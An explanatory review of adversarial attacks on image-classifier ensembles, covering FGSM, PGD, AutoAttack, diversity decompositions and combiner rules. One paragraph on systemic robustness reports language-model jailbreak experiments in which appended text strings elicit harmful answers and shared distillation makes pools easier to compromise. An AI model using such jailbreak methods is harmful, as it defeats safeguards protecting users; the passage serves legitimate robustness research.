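# Ensemble diversity and the training of weak members for adversarial robustness

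## Adversarial examples and ensembles: the background

An ensemble is a set of models whose outputs are combined into one prediction by a fixed rule. Ensembles have long been used to raise accuracy, since separately trained models make partly different mistakes. Researchers have also tried them as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. The hope is that an alteration that fools one network won't fool the others, so the combined prediction will still be correct. Whether this happens depends heavily on how the networks are trained, so most of the research is on training methods. Nearly all of the experiments use small image classifiers.

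### From pixels to probabilities

A neural network that sorts images into $K$ classes takes in the pixel values $x$ and computes one number per class, $z_1,\dots,z_K$. These numbers, the logits, may be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Each $p_i$ lies between 0 and 1, the probabilities sum to 1, and the network predicts the class with the largest $p_i$. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest probability also serves as the network's confidence. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the network's actual accuracy.

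The usual measure of error in training is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class $y$:

$$\ell(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the true class is the first and 2.41 if it is the third. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the network's weights and changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

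An attacker makes the same calculation with a different variable. The weights stay fixed, and the attacker computes the gradient with respect to the pixels and moves the pixels uphill. For cross-entropy that gradient is

$$\nabla_x \ell = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

A step along the gradient of the loss with respect to the input lowers the logit of the true class and raises the logits of the wrong classes, most strongly for the wrong class that already has the highest probability.

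### Adversarial examples and adversarial risk

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported adversarial examples in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried, both on small classifiers of handwritten digits and on AlexNet, a large network for photographs.

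A simple explanation followed a year later from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Take a linear model with $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$. If an attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, the output moves by $\epsilon m n$. No single input has changed by more than $\epsilon$, yet the total grows with $n$, and even a tiny colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step:

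$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(x,y)\right)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1, this one step made an ordinary network misclassify 89.4% of the handwritten digits in the standard MNIST dataset, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The formal quantity behind all this is the adversarial risk, which Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, write in essentially this form:

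$$R_{adv}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}(x)} \ell\left(f(x'),y\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of natural images and $\mathcal{B}(x)$ is the set of images that the attacker may use in place of $x$, normally those in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. The risk is the expected loss after the attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image. For the CIFAR images described below, $\epsilon$ is usually 8/255, so each colour value may change by at most 8 on its scale of 0 to 255, or about 3%.

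Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a realistic network, so papers report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a named attack and budget. They also report clean accuracy, the share it classifies correctly when the images are unaltered. An attack may miss adversarial examples that exist, so robust accuracy on a given test set is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst perturbations the budget allows. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look more robust than it is.

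### PGD and AutoAttack

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of both testing and training. It repeats the one-step attack in smaller steps:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point.
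3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project back into the permitted set, which means clipping any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original or left the valid range.
5. Return to step 2 until the iterations run out.

Each PGD step computes $x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}(x)}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x \ell(x^{t},y)\right)$, where $\Pi$ is the projection. Taking more steps can make the attack stronger. One defended CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

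Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that PGD can also fail outright. One cause is the fixed step size, and another is the cross-entropy loss. When $p_y$ is very close to 1, every term in the gradient formula above is close to 0, and computer arithmetic rounds the whole gradient to exactly zero. Multiplying a network's logits by a large constant can cause this without changing any of the network's decisions. The attacker then has no direction to follow, so the network appears robust. This defect is called gradient masking. One published CIFAR-10 defence scored 79.67% against a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss but 40.22% against Croce and Hein's full set of attacks.

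That set is AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune them for each defence:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD on a ratio of logit differences, which rescaling the logits leaves unchanged, aimed in turn at nine different wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces an error.
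- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 models without random components and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of them. For 13 models, the difference was more than 10 percentage points. AutoAttack is still in common use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a popular benchmark and relies on it.

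### What the attacker knows

A robustness figure also depends on the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights and gradients. A black-box attacker knows less, and Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, divide black-box attacks into three types. Score-based attacks use the model's output scores, and decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples against a substitute network, without querying the target, and then submits them to the target. PGD is a white-box attack, while AutoAttack combines three white-box attacks with one score-based attack, Square.

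Transfer also matters within an ensemble used as a defence, because an adversarial example made for one of its networks may fool the others.

### Adversarial training

The most dependable defence for a single network is to train it on attacks against itself. Mądry and colleagues state this as a problem of minimising a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \ell\left(\theta, x+\delta, y\right)\right]$$

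where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\mathcal{S}$ for the permitted changes. The expression being minimised is the adversarial risk. In practice the trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on them against the network as it currently stands, updates the weights on the altered images with their true labels, and goes on to the next batch. A theorem of Danskin's supports the shortcut of treating the altered images as ordinary training data: for smooth functions, the gradient at the inner maximum is a valid downhill direction for the whole problem. Real networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss fell steadily in the experiments anyway.

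Adversarial training needs a strong attack. At large perturbation budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to them and had no resistance to PGD. Adversarial training also lowered the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy, from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3%. Network size also matters, since very small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing and predicted the same class for every image.

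### Members and combiners

The networks in an ensemble are its members, and the rule that merges their outputs is the combiner. Write $h^i_c(x)$ for the probability that member $i$ of $N$ gives to class $c$. Three combiners cover most of the literature. Averaging takes the mean of the members' probabilities:

$$h_c(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h^i_c(x)$$

The maximum combiner keeps, for every class, the highest probability that any member gives it:

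$$h_c(x) = \max_{i} h^i_c(x)$$

Its outputs need not add up to 1. In both cases the prediction is the class with the largest $h_c(x)$. A majority vote ignores the probabilities and counts each member's top choice:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_c \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_{k} h^i_k(x) = c\right]$$

The rules can produce different labels for the same image. If two members give "cat" 0.55 and "dog" 0.45 while a third gives "dog" 0.95, voting selects cat, but averaging and taking the maximum both select dog.

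The simplest way to build an ensemble is to train each member alone from a different random start. The alternative is to train all the members at once on the same batches. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* that if the members share no weights and the joint loss is just the sum of their cross-entropies, minimising the sum is equivalent to minimising each member's loss separately. Joint training becomes useful once the loss includes a term that couples the members.

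### Why more networks may not help

Networks trained in similar ways tend to fail on the same inputs. Szegedy and his co-authors found that adversarial examples made for one network could also fool networks with different layers and networks trained on a completely separate half of the data. Examples made for one small digit-recognition network raised the error of a similar network to 20.3%, while examples made for the second raised the error of the first to only 6.6%. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network.

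The linear account predicts this, because a perturbation needs only to point roughly along a network's loss gradient, and networks that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this directly with an ensemble of twelve networks trained on MNIST from different random seeds. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the adversarial examples built against all twelve networks and 87.9% of those built against only one. Adding eleven networks therefore reduced the error rate by only about three points, and only when the attacker ignored them. The networks were undefended and the perturbation budget was large, so the result leaves open what better training might do.

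Other measurements show that transfer varies a great deal. Wang and colleagues used a plain iterative attack with a budget of 16/255 on ResNet-50, a common photograph classifier. The resulting images fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time, but they fooled VGG-16, an older design, 36.5% of the time and a vision transformer, which has a quite different structure, 7.5% of the time. GRA, a later attack designed for transfer, raised the rates to 84.6% for VGG-16 and 46.3% for the vision transformer. Low transfer under a plain attack is therefore weak evidence that two networks have different weaknesses.

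How well adversarial examples transfer between networks depends as much on how the networks were trained as on their design. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack computed on the network itself, and 64.2% when the attack was computed on a copy trained independently in the same way. The copy's examples caused about three fifths as much loss of accuracy as the direct attack. Examples from a copy with ordinary training caused almost no loss, leaving accuracy at 86.0%. In an ensemble of adversarially trained members, an attacker can therefore use any member as a good substitute for the others.

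All this makes it important to ask what the attacker aimed at. An attack on member $i$ follows the gradient of that member's loss, and its effect on the ensemble is a measure of transfer. An attack on the ensemble follows the gradient of the loss of the combined output, and a white-box attacker would choose it. For the averaging combiner the two have a simple relation:

$$\nabla_x \ell_{ens} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \nabla_x \ell_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{h^i_y(x)}{\sum_{j} h^j_y(x)}$$

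The attacker follows a weighted mean of the members' gradients, with the most weight on members that still assign high probability to the true class. Members that already misclassify the input drop out of the sum, so the attack concentrates on the rest. If the remaining members' gradients point in conflicting directions, they partly cancel and the attack progresses slowly. If they agree, the ensemble is hardly more difficult to attack than one network. Attacks on individual members alone are not a serious test of an ensemble defence.

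### The usual test bed

Most results on ensemble defences come from two datasets of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has the same size and split but 100 classes, which leaves 600 images per class instead of 6,000 and makes the task much harder.

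The usual member is ResNet-20, from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Its twenty layers with weights are one convolution, then three groups of six convolutions each, with 16, 32 and 64 filters respectively, and a final layer that produces the logits. Shortcut connections add the input of each pair of convolutions to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. ResNet-20 has only 0.27 million parameters and, with ordinary training, a test error of 8.75% on CIFAR-10.

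Deng and Mu use a typical set-up, with eight ResNet-20 members, a perturbation budget of 8/255, twenty-step PGD and AutoAttack. With averaging, the methods they compare reach clean accuracies of 81% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and robust accuracies under AutoAttack of 9% to 40%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy is 6% to 19%. Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for the single, much wider network of Mądry and colleagues. Because the networks differ so much in size, this comparison is a poor test of ensembling itself. The ensemble results show which training method works better among small networks, but they are weak evidence of the best achievable robustness.

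A designer can try to make an ensemble more robust than a set of models with the same weakness in three ways. The first is to add a diversity penalty to the training loss, which rewards members for differing in their outputs, gradients or vulnerabilities so that attacks transfer less between them. The second is to choose which member learns from which hard example, meaning an input that the ensemble gets wrong or only narrowly right. The third is to penalize confident errors by the weak member, meaning the member that does badly on a given input and can pull the ensemble's combined output toward its error.

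## What diversity means when inputs are under attack

The usual argument for diversity assumes that members err independently. Suppose an attack fools each of three members on 30% of images, independently of the others. It fools all three with probability $0.3^3 = 0.027$ and exactly two with probability $3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 = 0.189$, so a majority vote fails on 21.6% of images. With eleven such members, the vote fails on 7.8%. If the members always fail together, it fails on 30%, however many members there are.

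### Why joint attacks undermine independence

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove general versions of both cases. A Rashomon set is the collection of all models that perform almost as well as the best one, and the theorems concern a majority vote among $k$ of them, with $k$ odd. Let $p$ be an upper limit on each member's failure rate on attacked inputs, and let $p$ be below one half. If the failures are independent, then

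$$\Pr(\text{at least half fail}) \le \left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^k$$

The bound shrinks exponentially as members are added, but it is loose for small ensembles. With $p = 0.3$, it is 77% for three members, where the exact figure is 21.6%, and 0.015% for 101 members. The bound also requires $p$ to be below one half, which is a demanding condition. If three independent members each fail 60% of the time, their vote fails 64.8% of the time, more often than any one of them. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified about 56% of CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack, so an ensemble of similar members would not meet the condition if an attack worked that well on each of them.

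The second theorem replaces independence with a limit $\rho$ on the correlation between any two members' failures:

$$\Pr(\text{at least half fail}) \le \frac{V}{V+\left(\tfrac12-p\right)^2}, \qquad V = p(1-p)\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Here $V$ is an upper limit on the variance of the share of members that fail. It never falls below $p(1-p)\rho$, however many members there are, so the bound on the vote's failure rate no longer goes to zero. With $p = 0.3$ and an unlimited number of members, the bound levels off at 5% for a correlation of 0.01 and at 34% for a correlation of 0.1, which is higher than the 30% failure rate of a single member. The true failure rate may be much lower, since this is only an upper bound, but adding members cannot always bring it to zero. If one perturbation fools every member on 10% of images, the vote fails on at least 10% of images regardless of the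 number of members.

The correlation in this theorem depends on the attack as well as on the models. The same members can fail almost independently when the perturbation is random or aimed at another network, and almost always together when the attacker has searched for a perturbation that fools them all. Suppose an attacker has ten candidate perturbations for an image, and each candidate fools each of three members independently with probability 0.3. A randomly chosen candidate defeats the majority vote 21.6% of the time, compared with 30% for a single member. If the attacker can test all ten and keep the best one, the success rate rises to 91% against the vote and 97% against a single member. The ensemble's advantage almost disappears even though its members are as independent as before, and PGD searches far more than ten candidates.

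Linear models show the same effect geometrically. Hsu and colleagues consider an attack of Euclidean length $\eta$ built against a linear model with weights $\hat w$. For another linear model with weights $w$, the attack lowers the margin, the amount by which the model's score favours the true class, by $\eta\,\|w\|_2\cos(w,\hat w)$. If two members have perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, an attack on one doesn't change the other's margin. But an attack aimed midway between the two vectors lowers both margins by $0.71\eta$, since the cosine of 45 degrees is 0.71. With $k$ mutually perpendicular members, the joint attack lowers every margin by $\eta/\sqrt{k}$. For eight members, this is still 35% of the reduction from attacking one member directly, so an ensemble isn't immune just because attacks don't transfer between its members.

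*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proposes measuring an ensemble's vulnerability by the size of the cone of directions that lower every member's confidence at once. For two members, the cone is empty only when their gradients point in exactly opposite directions, which is unlikely for networks trained on the same task. Methods that penalise the cosine between members' gradients, such as the one in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019), try to shrink this cone.

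Joint attacks are sometimes hard to find. On six tabular datasets, Hsu and colleagues picked up to ten decision trees that disagreed with one another as much as possible, then searched exhaustively for perturbations that fooled all of them at once. Accuracy under this attack rose with the number of trees. However, the search had to fool every tree, whereas an attacker needs to fool only a majority to defeat a vote. The search also took exponential time, because decision trees have no gradients. Against neural networks, a joint attack needs only one extra gradient per member at each step, so the result is weak evidence about the image classifiers used in most ensemble research.

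### Ambiguity

Without an attacker, squared loss gives an exact account of what disagreement is worth. Let $f_j(x)$ be the numerical output of member $j$, let $\bar f(x)$ be the average over $m$ members and let $y$ be the correct value. Then

$$(\bar f(x)-y)^2 = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m (f_j(x)-y)^2 - \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m (f_j(x)-\bar f(x))^2$$

The ensemble's loss equals the members' average loss minus the spread of their predictions around the average prediction. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, called this spread the ambiguity. It doesn't involve the target $y$, so they could estimate it from unlabelled data.

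Suppose the correct value is 1 and two members output 0.5 and 1.3. Their average loss is 0.17, the ambiguity is 0.16, and the ensemble, which outputs 0.9, has a loss of 0.01. If the members instead output 0.1 and 1.7, the ambiguity and the average loss both rise by 0.48, to 0.64 and 0.65, so the ensemble's loss is still 0.01. Greater ambiguity lowers the ensemble's loss only if the members' average loss rises by less than the ambiguity does.

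Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, proved exact decompositions of this kind for a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. They concluded that designers should balance diversity against the members' other errors instead of maximising it. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) is mainly about attacks built on several networks at once, but it suggests a similar trade-off for defenders. An ensemble with very low loss on attacked inputs may be overfitted and have little diversity, while one with maximum diversity may fit those inputs badly.

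### Diversity under attack

An attacker complicates the decomposition because each member has its own worst perturbation, and the ensemble's worst perturbation may be different from all of them. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, define adversarial diversity as the gap between the members' average worst-case loss and the worst-case loss of the ensemble:

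$$D = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \max_{\delta}\,(f_j(x+\delta)-y)^2 \;-\; \max_{\delta}\,(\bar f(x+\delta)-y)^2$$

where $\delta$ ranges over the permitted perturbations. This gap has two sources. One is ordinary ambiguity, measured at the attacked input. The other is the attacker's need to compromise: a single perturbation has to serve against the whole ensemble, so it usually does less harm to each member than that member's own worst perturbation would.

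Guo and colleagues proved that computing $D$ exactly is NP-hard, even for two networks, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every instance. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain form can be made true. The network's inputs represent the formula's variables, and an attacker sets each one to true or false by pushing it up or down. Maximum and minimum operations, which an ordinary ReLU network can carry out, represent "or" and "and". Guo and colleagues then build two such networks whose average always has a worst-case loss of 1, while each network alone reaches a certain higher loss only if the formula can be made true. An algorithm that computes $D$ could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT. This worst-case result leaves open how well $D$ can be estimated for the networks people train in practice.

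To get a usable formula, Guo and colleagues treat each member as linear within the perturbation budget, so that $f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)^\top\delta$. If the budget limits the $p$-norm of the perturbation to $\epsilon$, the worst-case loss becomes

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}(f(x+\delta)-y)^2 = \left(|f(x)-y| + \epsilon\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_q\right)^2, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

For the usual limit on each pixel value, $q = 1$ and the gradient norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Expanding the square for each member and for the ensemble, then subtracting, splits $D$ into three terms. The ensemble's adversarial loss is the members' average adversarial loss minus all three:

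- Prediction diversity, $\frac1m\sum_j (f_j-\bar f)^2$, is the classical ambiguity on the unaltered input.
- Gradient diversity, $\frac{\epsilon^2}{m}\sum_j\left(\|\nabla f_j\|_q^2-\|\nabla \bar f\|_q^2\right)$, is large when the members have steep gradients that cancel in the average.
- Cross diversity, $\frac{2\epsilon}{m}\sum_j\left(\|\nabla f_j\|_q\,|f_j-y|-\|\nabla\bar f\|_q\,|\bar f-y|\right)$, depends on how steepness and error go together across the members.

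Prediction diversity doesn't depend on the attack budget, cross diversity grows in proportion to it, and gradient diversity grows with its square, so the largest term shifts from prediction diversity to gradient diversity as the budget increases. Guo and colleagues trained up to twelve small convolutional networks separately on two of the CIFAR-10 classes and measured all three terms at a pixel budget of 8/255 and a Euclidean budget of 128/255. Gradient and cross diversity were generally larger than prediction diversity at both budgets.

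The cross term can be negative. For example, if one member has zero error and a gradient norm of 2, and another has an error of 2 and zero gradient, their average has an error of 1 and a gradient norm of 1. Prediction diversity is 1, gradient diversity is $\epsilon^2$ and cross diversity is $-2\epsilon$, for a total of $(1-\epsilon)^2$. At a budget of $\epsilon = 1$ the total is zero, although the members differ sharply in both outputs and gradients. The cross term is negative here because each member is either inaccurate or steep, while their average is somewhat of both.

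For cross-entropy loss with two classes there are only two terms. Here $f_j$ is a logit and $y$ is 0 or 1. Write $\tilde p_j$ for the prediction of member $j$ under its own worst perturbation and $\tilde p$ for the prediction of the ensemble under the ensemble's worst perturbation. The ensemble's adversarial loss is then the average individual adversarial loss minus

$$\underbrace{\frac{r}{m}\sum_{j}\left(\|\nabla f_j\|_q-\|\nabla\bar f\|_q\right)}_{\text{gradient diversity}} \quad\text{and}\quad \underbrace{\frac1m\sum_{j}\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p,\,\tilde p_j)}_{\text{cross diversity}}$$

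KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The weight $r$ equals $\epsilon$ times the probability that the attacked ensemble assigns to the wrong class. Neither term can be negative. Prediction diversity is part of the cross term, which at a budget of zero measures how much the members disagree on the unaltered input. As the budget grows, the attacked ensemble moves towards the wrong class, $r$ approaches $\epsilon$, and gradient diversity comes to dominate. An ensemble that remains confidently right under attack benefits little from gradient diversity, because $r$ is close to zero.

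This version applies to ensembles that average logits. For ensembles that average probabilities, which is more common, the formula isn't exact even when the members are linear.

### Two ensembles with equal cosines

Many earlier methods measure diversity by the average cosine of the angle between members' gradients. Guo and colleagues give an example in which two ensembles match on that measure, and on average individual loss, but differ in robustness. The input is $x = (1, 0)$, the correct value is 1 and the attacker may move the input a Euclidean distance of up to 2. The members of ensemble A are

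$$f_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad f_2 = x_1 - 3x_2$$

and those of ensemble B are

$$f_3 = abx_1 + bx_2, \qquad f_4 = abx_1 - bx_2, \qquad a = \frac{\sqrt5-1}{2}\approx 0.618, \quad b\approx 1.99$$

In ensemble A, both members output exactly 1, so their errors are zero and their worst-case losses depend only on their gradients. The gradients are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-3)$, with norms $\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt{10}$, so the worst-case losses are $(2\sqrt2)^2 = 8$ and $(2\sqrt{10})^2 = 40$, which average 24. The averaged model is $x_1 - x_2$, whose gradient has norm $\sqrt2$, so the ensemble's worst-case loss is 8. In ensemble B, both members output about 1.23 and each has a worst-case loss of 24. Their average is about $1.23x_1$, with an error of 0.23 and a gradient norm of 1.23, so the ensemble's worst-case loss is $(0.23 + 2\times1.23)^2 \approx 7.2$.

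| | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between gradients | −0.447 | −0.447 |
| Average individual adversarial loss | 24 | 24 |
| Prediction diversity | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient diversity | 16 | 15.8 |
| Cross diversity | 0 | 1.0 |
| Ensemble adversarial loss | 8 | 7.2 |

All four functions are linear, so the decomposition is exact. Ensemble B has slightly less gradient diversity than A and is more robust only because of the cross term. A method that compared only gradients, even by both length and direction, would wrongly rank A as more robust.

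The difference in loss is only about 10%, and the example was built to make a point. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, an ensemble's adversarial loss kept falling as they added networks, while the average cosine stayed almost constant. This shows that the average cosine can't be used to compare ensembles of different sizes. It is weaker evidence about ensembles of the same size, because averaging more gradients shortens their mean even when every pair keeps the same angle. *Exploiting Joint Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations* also regularises the magnitudes of the gradients, although Guo and colleagues cite it as relying on cosines alone.

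### What the linear approximation leaves out

The formulas use the gradient at the original image and assume it stays the same across the whole budget. For a linear model, the one-step FGSM attack is the strongest attack under a pixel budget. Real networks are nonlinear, which is why twenty steps of PGD lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by about ten points more than one step did. Two members may have perpendicular gradients at the original image and nearly parallel ones a short distance away, where the attack ends up.

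Gradient masking is a particular problem. A member whose gradient is close to zero at the original image appears almost immune in the formula, however much its output changes slightly further away. A training method that optimises the first-order terms could therefore improve them by flattening the surface around the training images, with no gain in robustness.

Guo and colleagues considered adding second-order terms, which describe the curvature. Even for a Euclidean budget, the worst perturbation then depends on the root of a high-degree polynomial, for which they had no closed-form solution. That leaves no formula for the worst-case loss that could be split into separate diversity terms in the same way.

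### Systemic adversarial robustness

Another approach is to run attacks and count how many it takes to break a group of models. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, define a measure of this kind for a pool of $M$ models, which may be separate products with no combiner. For a given input $x$ and a target share $c$ of the pool,

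$$\mathrm{SAR}_c = \frac1M\,\min\left\{\,|V| \;:\; \text{the inputs in } V \text{ together fool at least } cM \text{ models}\right\}$$

where $V$ is a set of permitted alterations of $x$. A model counts as fooled if at least one input in $V$ fools it. Suppose that the pool has 20 models and the target is 85%, or 17 models. If no single input fools 17, but one fools nine and another fools eight of the rest, systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) is 2/20, or 0.1. Low values mean that the models share weaknesses. If no set of inputs reaches the target, SAR is set to 1.

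Finding the minimum is again NP-hard in general, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a greedy procedure. They attack all the models jointly, remove those that the resulting input fools, and repeat with the rest until they have fooled the target number of models, $\tau$. With a perfect joint attack, the number of inputs is at most $1 + \ln\tau$ times the true minimum, a factor of 3.8 for 17 models. Real attacks are imperfect by an amount nobody can measure, so the estimate is only an upper bound on SAR, and a weak attack makes the pool look safer than it is, as it does with robust accuracy.

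Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on three pools of 20 MNIST classifiers. The models in the least diverse pool differed only in their random starting weights. The middle pool also varied the training data and regularisation, and the most diverse pool added different architectures, mostly convolutional networks. At a pixel budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the most diverse pool had a much higher SAR than the other two, and its SAR remained the highest at larger budgets. Shared weaknesses may not explain the whole difference, because SAR also rises when models are individually harder to fool, and the convolutional networks may have been harder to fool.

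The next experiment used distillation, in which "student" models learn from the outputs of a "teacher". The teacher, a larger network with 99.5% accuracy on MNIST, labelled 240,000 further images of digits, and the 20 models of the most diverse pool trained on those labels. The number of attacks needed to fool 85% of the pool fell substantially, but the success rate of attacks on individual models hardly changed, so testing each model separately would have missed the effect. Because the comparison was with the same models before distillation, it cannot separate the effect of the shared teacher from that of the 240,000 shared training images.

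Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. The attacker adds a short string of text to a harmful request, and a model counts as compromised if a separate classifier judges its answer harmful. In a pool of six models, compromising all of them took 3.26 different strings on average. That average fell to 3.07 after the models were trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and to 1.73 after further training on outputs of Anthropic's Claude Opus. In a more varied pool of eight, it fell from 5.41 to 4.07 and then to 3.82. Part of the decline may have occurred because fine-tuning can make each model easier to break on its own. In a third pool, of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3% after training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs, but SAR at a target of 85% fell by 15.0%.

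An ensemble is more vulnerable than a pool of separate products, because an attacker needs only one input that defeats the combined prediction. A majority vote is vulnerable if a single perturbation can fool more than half of the members. This can happen even when the SAR is high at a target of 85%. In the pool of 20 above, one input could fool eleven models, and other inputs would still have to fool six more to reach the target.

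## How members' outputs are combined, and how one weak member can decide the result

With two of the three common combiners, averaging and taking the maximum, a single weak member can decide the result. Suppose there are two classes and three members. Two members give the true class 0.6, and the third gives the wrong class 0.95, which leaves 0.05 for the true class. A majority vote, the third combiner, selects the true class by two to one. The average score for the true class is $(0.6+0.6+0.05)/3 = 0.417$, so averaging selects the wrong class. The maximum combiner also selects the wrong class, because 0.95 is the highest score any member gives.

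### Limits on one member's influence

One of $N$ members can move an average of probabilities by at most $1/N$. In the example, the third member overrules the other two once its wrong-class score passes 0.7. If seven members gave the true class 0.6, no eighth member could overrule them, because the true class would still average at least 0.525. With the maximum combiner, one wrong-class score above 0.6 is enough to change the result, however many members disagree.

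Some ensembles average logits instead, and logits have no upper limit. With two classes, a probability of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of 0.41 between the logits, and a probability of 0.95 to a gap of 2.94. One member that gives the wrong class 0.95 therefore outweighs seven that give the right class 0.6, although averaging their probabilities would pick the right class.

Voting limits each member's influence to one vote. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which applies voting to panels of language models acting as judges, gives a sufficient condition for a robust vote, which is that a majority of members each return the correct answer under every permitted alteration. This is stricter than necessary, and *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) requires only that no single alteration makes the combined result wrong. For example,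 if three members each fail only under a different alteration, none of them is robust, but the vote is always correct because the other two outvote the one that fails.

For ensembles of defended image classifiers, *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) reports that voting outperformed summing logits. Such comparisons need care because a vote's gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient-based attacker has to use a smooth substitute, such as the members' logits, and a poor substitute makes the vote look more robust than it is. Voting also ignores confidence, so a confident member that is right can be outvoted by unsure members that are wrong.

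Other rules keep the scores but limit the effect of outliers. CrossMax, from *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), first shifts the logits so that a constant offset doesn't give any member more influence, then takes the median or the $k$-th highest score for each class. In the three-member example, the median probabilities are 0.6 for the true class and 0.4 for the wrong one, so the median rule selects the true class.

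A designer can also change how confident the members are. *MixedNUTS* (2024) points out that rescaling one member's logits can change the ensemble's prediction without changing that member's own. Dividing the third member's logits by four lowers its wrong-class score from 0.95 to 0.68, and the average then favours the true class by 0.51 to 0.49. Penalising confident errors during training has a similar aim, though averaging already tends to make ensembles underconfident.

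Members can also be weighted unequally. Suppose a robust member has weight $\alpha$ and an accurate but fragile one has weight $1-\alpha$. The weighted average still picks the true class, however badly the fragile member fails, if the robust member's score for that class exceeds its score for every other class by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the required margin is 0.25. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) derives certified radii for such mixtures without assuming that the fragile member is robust at all.

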